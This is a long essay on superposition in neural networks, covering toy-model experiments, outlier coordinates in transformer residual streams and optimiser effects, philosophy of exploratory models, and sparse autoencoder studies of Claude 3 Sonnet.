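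At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Such a neuron looks monosemantic until you examine inputs that activate it more weakly. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models. The resemblance is only qualitative, but it gives a reason to distrust descriptions of neurons based on their strongest activations.

Elhage and colleagues also worked out how one of these networks shares a neuron between two features. Suppose a neuron receives x₁ with weight 2 and x₂ with weight −½, and sends its activation to output 1 with weight ½ and to output 2 with weight 2. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to output 1, which is correct, and 4 to output 2, which should be 0. If only feature 2 is active, with value −1, the activation is ½. The neuron adds 1 to output 2, which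 is correct, and only ¼ to output 1. With weights of equal size, the error would be 1 in both cases. The uneven weights concentrate nearly all the interference on output 2, where a second neuron can cancel it. The second neuron responds when x₁ is positive and pushes output 2 below zero, and the output ReLU then sets it to zero. Elhage and colleagues called this pattern asymmetric superposition with inhibition.

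Comparing losses across sparsity levels cannot measure how much extra computation superposition provides, because changing the sparsity also changes the task. Comparing a model at one sparsity level with a network that computes 20 features perfectly and ignores the rest would avoid that problem. A later dispute centred on comparisons of this kind.

Computing features takes a wider layer than storing them. For a fixed number of active features, the width needed for storage grows only logarithmically with the number of features stored. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons for a broad class of problems, including logical operations on pairs of inputs. A layer of m neurons can therefore compute no more than about m²/log m features. *Feature Superposition in Neural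 Networks* points out that the bound is for an architecture that must be able to learn any task in a large family, and that a network built for one task may need fewer neurons.

### A dispute over compressed computation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, introduced a task that seemed to provide a cleaner example. A network with 50 ReLU neurons receives 100 sparse features and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each. A residual connection adds the input xᵢ directly to the neurons' output, so the neurons only have to compute ReLU(xᵢ). The trained network had a lower loss than a naive network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and none of the others, so it appeared to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They suspected that it depended less on sparsity than it should and might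 be subtly different from computation in superposition.

Heimersheim, one of Braun's co-authors, then supervised a study that traced the advantage to an accident of the design. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which began as a post of the same name in June 2025, looked at how the features enter the network. Each feature has a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and random directions are only nearly perpendicular. The residual connection therefore delivers a slightly mixed copy of the input. They showed that the neurons are in effect learning

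y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M holds the small overlaps between the random directions. Fitting the second term lowers the loss without computing any additional ReLU functions.

When Bhagat and colleagues set the mixing term M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution on sparse data. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further without M. When they replaced M with random matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the entries until their standard deviation reached about 0.03. M is therefore the likely source of the advantage, and the apparent shared computation was largely a response to interference in the embedding. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the curves come from single runs, and Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network uses M.

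In July 2026, a small change to the same task led to the opposite result. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it M, and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. The fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily relative to small ones. If one feature has an error of 1 and another has none, the total penalty is 1 under either rule. If both errors are 0.8, the total is 1.28 with squares but 0.82 with fourth powers, so the fourth-power penalty favours computing both features roughly over computing one perfectly.

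When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained their network on squared errors, it computed half the features and ignored the rest. When they used fourth powers of the errors instead, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was 28 times higher than the network's. Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to ten to twelve combinations. To check that the combinations matter, they moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output was then the strongest.

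They write that until very recently there were no toy models in which computation in superposition arose through training. The absolute-value network of 2022, which used squared errors, seems to be a counterexample. Squared errors may have been enough because that network had a ReLU on its output, which removes negative interference. The later network has no such ReLU. The 2022 result is still evidence that shared computation is possible for certain tasks and loss functions, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce it for others.

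### Where the term came from

The idea of a privileged basis predates the toy networks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used the term nearly nine months earlier in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They defined a privileged basis as one where some aspect of the architecture, such as a ReLU, encourages features to align with the axes. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, they said that the neurons of the MLP layers have a privileged basis, because these layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, while the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has none. They claimed no novelty for such points.

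The claim that the toy models supplied the concepts is therefore weaker here than for phase change, because the 2021 paper already had the term, the definition and the rotation argument. The toy networks added an example in which researchers can insert one ReLU and see features move onto the axes, then make the data sparser and see them share neurons again. They also showed that the architecture alone does not determine whether the axes are special, since a network may learn to work around its ReLU, which the original definition did not allow for.

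### Special axes where theory predicted none

The most instructive use of the concept came in 2023 and involved a real language model. Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any of the others. This was not what some researchers expected. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same behaviour. Researchers who accepted this argument expected the coordinates to look alike.

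Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) pointed out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the position of these values is more surprising than their size. A strong feature with a random direction in d dimensions contributes about 1/√d of its length to each coordinate, which is under 3 percent when d is 1,280. If the feature appears as a huge value in one coordinate, something must have aligned it with that axis.

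They studied a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the dimensions had outliers, which they defined as values above 6 or below −6. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured the kurtosis of each activation vector, treating its coordinates as a sample:

kurtosis = average of (a − μ)⁴ / (average of (a − μ)²)²

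Here a is the value of a coordinate and μ is the mean over all the coordinates. If features have random directions, the coordinates should follow a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. A vector with a single non-zero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The measured values were far above 3, and they fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations. A kurtosis far above 3 indicates that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that they are ordinary.

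Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then looked for what made the axes special. One possible cause was layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations and treats each coordinate slightly differently. They replaced it with a version that works the same way however the axes are rotated, and the outliers remained. To test another possible cause, rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, they rotated all the matrices of a trained model, and its loss hardly changed.

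The most informative test was to train models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. In one model every layer used the same rotation, so the layers computed in different axes from those of the stream. Kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3 in the stream's axes but stayed high in the axes the layers used. In another model every read and write had a different rotation, and the outliers almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer does not need special axes to work. The special axes seemed to arise when many layers trained in the same coordinates.

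By elimination, this pointed to Adam, the standard optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates). Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates just rotates the update. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of (1, 0.1), Adam's first step is about the same size in both coordinates. If the coordinates were rotated, the step would go in a different direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attributed the effect to Adam and said another mechanism was conceivable.

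### The optimiser and other causes

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion by training small GPT-2-style models with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with a related method that also rescales each weight's update, and about 3 with ordinary gradient descent. Gradient descent trained more slowly and gave worse predictions, so they built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them. This version removed the outliers without harming performance. Because it differs from Adam only in its choice of coordinates, this is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on coordinates causes the effect.

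Engineers care about the result because outliers make it hard to compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. A few huge values stretch the scale, so rounding erases differences among the rest. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising*, used kurtosis to study how architecture and optimiser affect the outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, extended this work to a model with 1.4 billion parameters and measured excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0.

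| Training method, after 100 billion tokens | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon for all layers | 361.35 |
| Muon, with changes to normalisation and embeddings | 0.04 |

Muon is an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole, without rescaling individual weights. When Park and colleagues replaced Adam with Muon, about four fifths of the excess kurtosis disappeared. The rest disappeared only when they also gave every coordinate the same normalisation scale and added a trainable matrix next to the embeddings, so the optimiser is not the only cause, at least in a model of this size. Changing the normalisation alone is not enough either, since both Kaul's group and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that outliers persist under Adam when all coordinates share one scale. With all the changes, the model stayed free of outliers through a trillion tokens of training.

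The rotation argument wrongly predicted that the residual stream would have no privileged basis, but the concept of a privileged basis helped researchers investigate why. It connected the outliers, otherwise an engineering nuisance, to theory. It let researchers predict what a stream without a privileged basis should look like, down to a kurtosis of 3, and list the parts of a transformer that could break the symmetry, each of which they could change and test. The rotation argument holds for what a finished transformer computes, but it left out the training procedure. The definition of a privileged basis now has to include training as well as architecture.

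The extension also loosened the concept. In 2021, a privileged basis meant one that encourages features to align with the axes, which is why it mattered for interpreting neurons. Kurtosis shows only that some coordinates behave differently from the rest. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates are a by-product of the optimiser and do not correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, since the same ones stand out whatever text the model reads. If so, an axis can be special without being interpretable, and finding a privileged basis by this test does not show that any neuron has a meaning.

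The toy networks contributed little to this episode. The prediction came from the 2021 analysis of transformers, and the 2022 paper repeated it when it listed the residual stream as an example of a non-privileged basis. None of the later experiments on optimisers needed a toy network of superposition.

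## What the toy networks show to be possible, and whether they represent anything

Models can also teach scientists what is possible. Elhage and colleagues showed that some networks can store five features in two dimensions by training small networks that did so. It is harder to say what this implies about large networks. Michela Massimi, a philosopher of science, has written about a similar difficulty in physics, where researchers build models of particles that may not exist. On her account, a model can be about something without describing it accurately.

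### Models of what may not exist

*Perspectival modeling* (Massimi 2018) begins with a puzzle about models that contradict one another. Physicists have modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of incompressible fluid, as protons and neutrons in concentric shells, as clusters of protons and neutrons, and as a collection of quarks. A realist about science wants good models to be at least partly true. But if each of these models is right about what a nucleus essentially is, the nucleus has several incompatible natures.

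Massimi answered that the puzzle depends on too narrow an idea of representation, in which features of a model correspond one to one with features of its target. Such a match is not enough to make something a scientific model. Her son's Meccano version of the Forth Bridge and a picture of the bridge on a stamp both match the real bridge, but neither is a scientific model. Some scientific models are not meant to match anything one to one, because nobody knows whether their targets exist.

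She called these perspectival models, and later hypothetical ones. In her view they still represent, because they are about a possibility, though the modeller does not know whether it is actual or fictional. She counts them as a special class of exploratory model. Scientists use them to work out what is physically conceivable, as a guide to what is physically possible.

### Particles that nobody has seen

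Her examples come from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Physicists there have looked for supersymmetric particles, hypothetical partners of the known ones, such as a "squark" for each quark. The minimal version of the theory has about 120 adjustable numbers, which fix the masses of the particles and the ways they decay. The ATLAS detector team used a reduced version with 19. Even that is too many to search exhaustively, since trying ten values of each number would give 10¹⁹ combinations. The team therefore sampled at random, and from a pool of 500 million combinations it took 310,327 that agreed with constraints such as the measured mass of the Higgs boson.

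Each of these combinations describes a possible set of supersymmetric particles, and the descriptions conflict. The Higgsino, one of these particles, has a mass of 2,800 GeV (a unit used for particle masses) in one combination and 4,000 GeV in another. This is not a problem, because physicists treat the combinations as candidates and discard those that are inconsistent with their data. Massimi emphasises that there are many such models, that each gives only a partial account, and that they serve their purpose jointly.

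The CMS experiment, also at CERN, used simpler models. One of them has only two adjustable numbers, the mass of a "top squark" and the mass of the lighter particle it would decay into. For each pair of masses, the physicists calculated how many extra collisions of a certain type they should have recorded. They excluded the pair if such a signal had less than a 5 percent chance of producing a count as low as the one they saw. The result is a chart of the two masses, with a boundary marking which pairs are excluded. Physicists who work on different versions of the theory can all use the chart because it doesn't depend on the many other numbers that differ between versions.

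Massimi attaches great importance to exclusions. She argues that if experiments eventually ruled out every candidate, physicists would still have made progress by learning something about what does not exist. The models would have succeeded even though none of them matched anything. This part of her account looks promising for the toy networks because it separates a model's success from its accuracy. But the models at CERN excluded nothing by themselves. Physicists used them to decide what to look for, and the collisions provided the evidence.

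### Maxwell's wheels and vortices

Massimi's later paper, *Two Kinds of Exploratory Models* (2019), compares hypothetical models with fictional ones, whose targets scientists know do not exist. Her example is James Clerk Maxwell's mechanical model of the ether, the medium that physicists of his time thought filled all space. Maxwell pictured a honeycomb of tiny spinning cells, whose rotation stood for a magnetic field. Neighbouring cells turning the same way would rub against each other, so he put small idle wheels between them, as an engineer might between two gears. The movement of these wheels stood for an electric current. When one row of cells speeds up, it pushes the wheels beside it, which set the next row turning. This gave Maxwell a mechanical picture of induction, in which a changing magnetic field produces a current.

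No such honeycomb exists. Maxwell sometimes distinguished between things that might exist and things he had made up. *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals* (2020) recounts that he described the imaginary fluid in his study of lines of force as "merely a collection of imaginary properties", not as a hypothetical fluid.

The toy network doesn't fit either category exactly. It isn't fictional, since anyone can train one. Large networks also exist, unlike supersymmetric particles. The hypothetical part is that large networks may store more features than they have dimensions. In this respect the toy network is closer to the models at CERN, because researchers in 2022 did not know whether superposition occurred in large networks and did not treat it as a fiction.

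### What a scientist can conceive

Scientists can imagine almost anything, so Massimi uses physical conceivability to separate useful imagining from the rest. Something is physically conceivable for a scientist or a scientific community if imagining it fits their knowledge and concepts and is consistent with the laws of nature they know. Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff quote and discuss this definition in a chapter of *Modeling the Possible* (2025), which they edited with Knuuttila and Rami Koskinen.

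Scientists can use known laws in two ways when they imagine possibilities. In law-bounded conceiving, the laws limit what a scientist may imagine. The ATLAS team could choose almost any masses for its particles, but it kept to certain conservation laws. A scientist can also use the laws to work out what to imagine, which is called law-driven conceiving. Maxwell knew Faraday's law of induction and Helmholtz's equations for fluid motion, and he reasoned by analogy from fluids, which he understood better, to magnetic fields.

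Massimi holds that both kinds yield knowledge about what is possible, which in Maxwell's case is knowledge of what could cause induction. Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff find the law-bounded kind promising if the modeller knows the relevant laws. They find the law-driven kind harder to follow. An analogy between fluids and magnetism can justify a conclusion only if the two are alike in the right way, and they find it unclear what Maxwell was comparing and whether the laws limited the comparison or were part of it. A sceptic could say that Maxwell's model helped him discover the right equations but gave him no knowledge of possible causes.

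The 2022 research on superposition contained something like both kinds. Elhage and colleagues borrowed ideas about phase changes from physics and about sparse signals from compressed sensing, which resembles Maxwell's use of fluids. They also trained the networks rather than only conceiving of them, and some of the results surprised them.

### Two senses of "possible"

Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff have a more general objection about the word "possible". Something is epistemically possible if it may be true for all we know. It is objectively possible if the world really could be that way, whatever anyone knows. Something can be possible in either sense without being possible in the other. Someone who has never calculated the thousandth digit of pi can say that it may be a 7, but if it isn't a 7, it could never have been one. A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, but anyone who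 saw it land knows that it didn't.

A separate paper, *Epistemic and Objective Possibility in Science*, argues that Massimi slides between these two senses. Her wording gives grounds for this criticism. In 2018 she wrote that perspectival models concern "either epistemic or objective modalities". She described their task as mapping what is physically possible, which sounds objective, but also as advancing knowledge of what might be real, which sounds epistemic.

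The definition of physical conceivability has the same problem, because it refers to the laws that scientists *know*. An idea can be consistent with every known law and still break an unknown one. Massimi's 2018 paper contains an example. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning metals release a substance called phlogiston. This was consistent with the laws they knew, so they could physically conceive of it, but it doesn't follow that metals could really have released phlogiston. Consistency with current knowledge is roughly what philosophers call epistemic possibility, and it is too weak to establish objective possibility.

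When physicists at CERN exclude a particle of a certain mass, they learn that no such particle exists, or at least that the evidence is strongly against it. This rules out an epistemic possibility, but it does not show that the laws of nature could not have allowed one. For physicists who want to know what the world contains, ruling out the epistemic possibility is more useful. Massimi's argument about progress through exclusion therefore holds if she means epistemic possibility throughout, but her claim that conceiving is a guide to what is physically possible needs more support.

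One fix would be to require that an idea be consistent with the true laws, known or unknown. Physical conceivability would then guarantee physical possibility, but scientists could not be sure they had physically conceived of anything, since they cannot check an idea against laws they haven't discovered.

Massimi does not seem to have published a direct reply to Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff's chapter, but her later work on perspectival realism contains part of one. It separates the truth of a scientific claim, which depends on how the world is, from its justification, which depends on the methods and principles of a particular community. A community could then be justified in calling something possible and still be wrong, and later communities could correct it. This answers the charge that she makes possibility depend on what scientists know, but it does not show that consistency with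 known laws is enough to justify calling something possible.

### Three claims about superposition

The claim that the toy networks show superposition to be possible could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that small ReLU networks use superposition, that large networks could use it, or that large networks may be using it, as far as anyone knows.

Superposition occurs in actual small networks, as people can check by training one, so no theory of conceivability is needed to show that it is possible. The nearest parallel in the literature on possibility is synthetic biology. Knuuttila and colleagues mention researchers who added artificial letters to DNA's four-letter alphabet and made genetic systems with six and eight letters. A working system of this kind is better evidence that life need not use only four letters than any argument from known laws.

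An actual example can also refute a general claim. The pentagon refutes the claim that a trained network never stores more features than it has dimensions. The rotated network with two features and two neurons refutes the claim that polysemantic neurons always indicate superposition. Both refutations hold even if the small networks resemble large ones only in being neural networks.

The claim that large networks *could* use superposition is about objective possibility, and it is ambiguous. It may mean only that some setting of a large network's weights would produce superposition, which is easy to show by construction. A space with 1,000 dimensions divides into 500 planes at right angles to one another. If each plane holds five features arranged in a pentagon, the space holds 2,500 features, and a following layer of 2,500 ReLU neurons can read them out just as the toy network does. The interference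 stays within each plane, so the large network works as well as 500 small ones.

But people who ask whether a language model could use superposition usually want to know whether *training* could produce it, given realistic data. A setting of the weights can exist even if training can't reach it. The same distinction arises in evolutionary biology. In another chapter of *Modeling the Possible*, the philosopher Marcel Weber treats a biological form as possible for an organism only if a series of genetic changes can reach it without passing through a lethal form. Training has no equivalent of a lethal form, but it can get stuck in a worse arrangement, as McGrath noticed with the two-feature network.

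One could argue from similarity that training could produce superposition in a large network. In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling proposes that scientists treat some models as "epistemic counterparts" of their targets. They find out by experience what is true of the model, and if the target is similar in the relevant respects, they may conclude that the same is possible for the target. Similarly, someone who has seen one cup break may conclude that another cup of the same make could break.

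The toy network seems well suited to this argument because, like many larger networks, it consists of weights, activations and ReLUs shaped by training. But it is hard to decide which similarities are relevant. Before Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiment with fourth powers, few people would have ranked the exponent in the loss among the most relevant. Language models have a different loss from either version of the toy network, and they do much more than copy their inputs.

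Another way is to vary the model. The philosopher Collin Rice, whose view Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff also discuss, points out that physically different systems can have the same large-scale behaviour. For example, a crude model of particles hopping around a grid can reproduce the flow of a real fluid. If a model behaves the same way after researchers change its details many times, they have some reason to think that those details don't matter. Later research on toy networks amounts to an unplanned test of this kind. Superposition persisted with thousands of features, with several nonlinear activation functions and with correlated words in place of independent features, but the pentagons and the sharp boundaries often did not. These results support the claim that training could produce superposition in a large network, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it could produce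 the same shapes there.

Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff object that this method already assumes some knowledge of the target. Placing a model and a target in the same class requires knowing that they behave alike, and whether toy and large networks behave alike is the question here. The variations show that superposition is robust among simple networks, so the burden of proof shifts to anyone who thinks that size or realistic data would prevent it. They do not prove that superposition occurs in any particular large network.

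The third claim, that large networks may be using superposition for all anyone knows, is the easiest to defend and the least informative. It was already true in 2020, when Olah and colleagues proposed superposition and nobody could rule it out. On the standard definition, the toy networks could not make it any truer. People can assert more possibilities of this kind about a subject when they know less about it. The philosopher John Norton, whom Knuuttila and colleagues quote, complains that such claims permit people to assert possibilities "where prudence would dictate silence".

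Some philosophers prefer a stricter definition, on which something is epistemically possible only if existing knowledge partly supports it. By that standard the toy networks did make a difference. In 2020 one could reasonably doubt that training would ever produce superposition without help. After 2022 researchers knew that it does in simple cases, and under some of what conditions. This is far from showing that large networks do the same, but it removed one reason to doubt it.

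### What takes the place of laws

Massimi's account relies on known laws to constrain imagination, but interpretability has no established laws of how trained networks represent features. Biology is in a similar position. Knuuttila and colleagues note that it has few laws, if any, and that biologists need something else to limit what counts as biologically possible.

Mathematics supplies some of these constraints for neural networks. The kind of linear network that Elhage and colleagues studied never gains from superposition, and compressed sensing limits how many features a network can recover from a given number of dimensions. These results are theorems, so no discovery about nature can overturn them, and they apply to networks of any size that satisfy their assumptions. These constraints on the toy networks are more secure than those on the models at CERN, which include physical principles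 that could turn out to be false.

Researchers also know the architecture and the training procedure exactly, because people wrote them, but they may not know everything that follows from those rules. If the architecture stands in for known laws, the idea that a transformer's residual stream has no special axes passes Massimi's test. The idea still turned out to be wrong, largely because researchers had left a known rule, the Adam optimiser's update rule, out of the argument.

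Nothing comparable limits what researchers may assume about the data. No theory supports the uniform values, independence or chosen densities of the toy network's features, and researchers cannot look up the density of a real feature as physicists can look up the mass of the Higgs boson. If interpretability had laws about which features a language model needs and how often each is active, researchers could rule out many toy networks in advance as irrelevant, but at present they have to treat nearly all of them as candidates.

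This gap also explains why the toy networks are more useful for showing what is possible than for ruling possibilities out. The phase diagram for two features resembles the CMS chart. Its axes are density and relative importance, and it leaves out everything else about the network, so one could in principle look up the expected outcome for a pair of features from any source. At CERN, physicists could compare every point on the chart with a count of collisions. For a language model, researchers would have to know what its features are, how often each is active and how much each matters to the loss. Without those measurements, they can learn from the diagram what would happen under each condition, but they can't rule out any of those conditions for the language model.

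The map can also be incomplete. ATLAS sampled at random partly to avoid missing whole regions. Even for the two-feature network, which is simple enough to solve exactly, the first list of arrangements left out the merged one that McGrath found.

### The case that the networks are representations

So far this application of Massimi's ideas has treated the toy networks as tools for exploring possibilities. Elhage and colleagues described them in other terms. They called the networks "useful proxies" for studying the superposition that they suspected in real networks, and a proxy stands in for something else. They also proposed a test, which was whether the toy networks' predictions fit what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. They listed four agreements:

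- Polysemantic neurons exist. They form in toy networks with a ReLU in the hidden layer, and researchers have found them in many real networks.
- Polysemantic neurons often share a layer with neurons that have one clear meaning, in toy networks and in real ones.
- The share of polysemantic neurons rises in InceptionV1's later layers, where features are presumably rarer, as it does in toy networks with sparser data.
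- Neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. If that layer sorts out the meanings of ambiguous tokens, such as "die" in English and in German, its features would be very sparse, and the toy networks would lead one to expect a great deal of sharing.

The most serious objection to the thesis that the toy networks mainly supplied concepts is that they may represent real networks. If their makers built them to do so and checked them against real networks, they look like ordinary, though very simple, representational models.

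None of the four agreements seems to have been discovered because of the toy networks. Olah and colleagues had described both polysemantic neurons and neurons with a single meaning in 2020. The trend in InceptionV1 was an empirical observation, and the remark about language models came from the researchers' experience with them. Elhage and colleagues called the link between sparsity and superposition a major prediction of their model, but they compared it with facts they already knew.

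A fact known before a theory was proposed can still be good evidence for it. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's theory gave the right figure, and physicists rightly counted this in its favour. But the theory gave a precise number with nothing to adjust, whereas the agreements for the toy networks are qualitative and there is more freedom in how to interpret them.

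The existence of polysemantic neurons is the weakest of the four agreements as evidence, because researchers had proposed superposition to explain them. The mixture of neurons within a layer is slightly stronger evidence, since nobody designed the toy networks to produce it. The other two agreements depend on guesses about how sparse the features in particular layers are. If InceptionV1's later layers had contained fewer polysemantic neurons, one could have explained that too, by saying that later features matter more to the final classification and that important features are more likely to get a dimension to themselves. A stricter test would measure how often individual features occur and then predict which of them share neurons.

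In that case, the toy networks seem to help explain the four facts more than they were tested by them. In 1957 the philosopher William Dray described a type of explanation that historians use when they know that something happened but cannot see how it could have. Everyone knows that Rome fell, and an account of circumstances that could have led to its fall makes it less surprising, even if the evidence for those circumstances is incomplete. Similarly, the toy networks make it less surprising that a neuron responds to both cats and cars.

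In *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann take a compatible view of simple models in general. They argue that the purpose of toy models is to give scientists understanding. Toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory, such as Newton's mechanics, can show how a phenomenon actually arises, while those that stand alone, as the toy network does, can show only how it might arise. This view doesn't remove the objection, however, because a model that shows how polysemantic neurons might arise is still about polysemantic neurons.

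The philosopher James Nguyen strengthens the objection. According to Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff, he denies that toy models support only claims about what is possible. He thinks they represent real targets, often accurately, once people translate them properly. One of his examples is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which sellers know more than buyers about the cars' quality. In the model, no cars are sold even though there are willing buyers and sellers. Real used-car markets do not collapse completely, but the model may still support the less specific claim that unequal information makes a real market more prone to fail.

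The same translation works for the toy network. The translated claim would be that a network becomes more likely to use superposition when its features are sparse and outnumber its dimensions. This claim is about actual large networks, but it doesn't require language models to contain pentagons, and it could be true even if every number in the toy network is wrong for them. Elhage and colleagues made a similar translation when they placed more trust in superposition carrying over to large networks than in its geometry doing so. On Nguyen's view, the toy network represents large networks, and the four agreements give some support to how it represents them.

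### Whether the thesis survives

One reply is that a model's intended purpose does not settle what it does. Turing meant to model the growing embryo, but the lasting use of his equations came from elsewhere. Knuuttila similarly argues that a model's functions belong to its uses. The phrase "useful proxies" is therefore not enough to settle whether the toy networks represent anything. But if use settles it, some later uses count against the thesis. Liu and colleagues used the toy network to represent language models in their work on scaling, whatever Elhage and colleagues intended.

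The same model can also be used both to explore and to represent. Gelfert allows a model several functions at once, and Massimi explicitly says that her perspectival models are representational. The objection therefore loses most of its force, since showing that the toy networks represent something does not show that they weren't exploratory. Massimi supports the more limited claim that a model's success in exploration need not depend on how accurately it matches an actual system, but not the claim that exploratory models represent nothing.

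The claim that the toy networks chiefly supplied concepts can therefore be defended, although they did not supply only concepts. One way to make "chiefly" more precise is to ask what researchers would have to give up if large networks turned out to handle features quite differently from small ones. They would lose the four agreements, the explanation of scaling laws and Nguyen's translated claim, but they would keep the proof that ordinary training can produce superposition, the distinction between harmful and harmless overlaps, and the definition of feature dimensionality. They could also still ask whether a given feature is stored, shared or dropped, even if the answers were different in large networks.

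The concepts have already been useful in cases where networks did not behave like the original toy model. When Prieto and colleagues found overlaps that help a network, they described them as a kind of interference and used the older analysis to identify which assumption to change.

This defence has a limit, because even the conceptual contribution depends on large networks resembling the toy network in one respect. The terms can apply to a large network that doesn't share the toy network's geometry, sparsity or sudden switches, but all the measurements that go with them assume that the network stores features as directions that are added together. If a language model stored its features in some entirely different way, there would be no angles between them to measure, and neither "interference" nor "feature dimensionality" would describe anything inside it.

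## What the toy networks cannot establish about frontier models

Elhage and colleagues hoped that their work on toy networks would eventually help make large AI models safe. They thought researchers might learn to build models without superposition, or to list every feature in a model and use the list to show that the model lacks certain harmful mechanisms. Both approaches depend on large models using superposition, and the second also requires features to be separate and countable. A toy network cannot confirm either point by itself, because any inference from it to a large model needs a premise about the large model. Researchers have tested many of these premises with sparse autoencoders, the main tool for applying the idea of superposition to language models.

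### How a sparse autoencoder works

The toy network squeezes many features into a few dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder tries to reverse this. It takes a model's activation vector h, detects which of a large set of candidate features are active, and rebuilds h from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of candidate feature i. The autoencoder detects the feature with the direction eᵢ and the bias cᵢ, and writes it back with the direction dᵢ. The vector b is a fixed offset, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

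‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, scaled by λ. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce it by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

The penalty favours descriptions that use few features. Suppose that h has length 1 and lies halfway between two perpendicular candidate directions of length 1. Reconstructing h from those two takes a strength of 0.71 for each, so the penalty is 1.41λ. If a single candidate points along h, the penalty is only λ. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are active, which researchers call shrinkage. If one feature is active with true strength a, the autoencoder minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the best f is a − λ/2.

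*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 candidate features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many candidates were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

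| Candidate features | Dead | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

Many features were easy to interpret. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of programming error, from misspelt variable names to division by zero. When they turned this feature up, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they forced it far below zero, the model predicted what faulty code would have printed without the bug.

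These interventions are the best evidence in the study, because they show that the directions influence what the model does. Most of the features also did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample of features from the smallest autoencoder, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

Claude 3 Sonnet is now well behind the frontier, and the main critical studies of sparse autoencoders used open models with fewer than ten billion parameters. A finding about any of these models supports a claim about a current frontier model only if both models represent features in similar ways.

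### Whether large models use superposition, and how much

The toy networks show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. We can conclude that a language model uses it only if we also know that the model's features meet these conditions. Elhage and colleagues argued that they probably do. Language models contain information about little-known people, including several of the researchers themselves, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. There are probably more such people than a model has neurons.

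A model can represent a person without having a feature for that person alone. In a similar example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for New York State together identify New York City. A few thousand features could combine to describe a very large number of people.

In one sense, large models almost certainly use superposition. A language model distinguishes tens of thousands of tokens in a residual stream that usually has a few thousand dimensions. If each token counts as a feature, as in Liu and colleagues' work on scaling, there are more features than dimensions. It is harder to find out whether training also packs in many other features, such as concepts and intermediate results.

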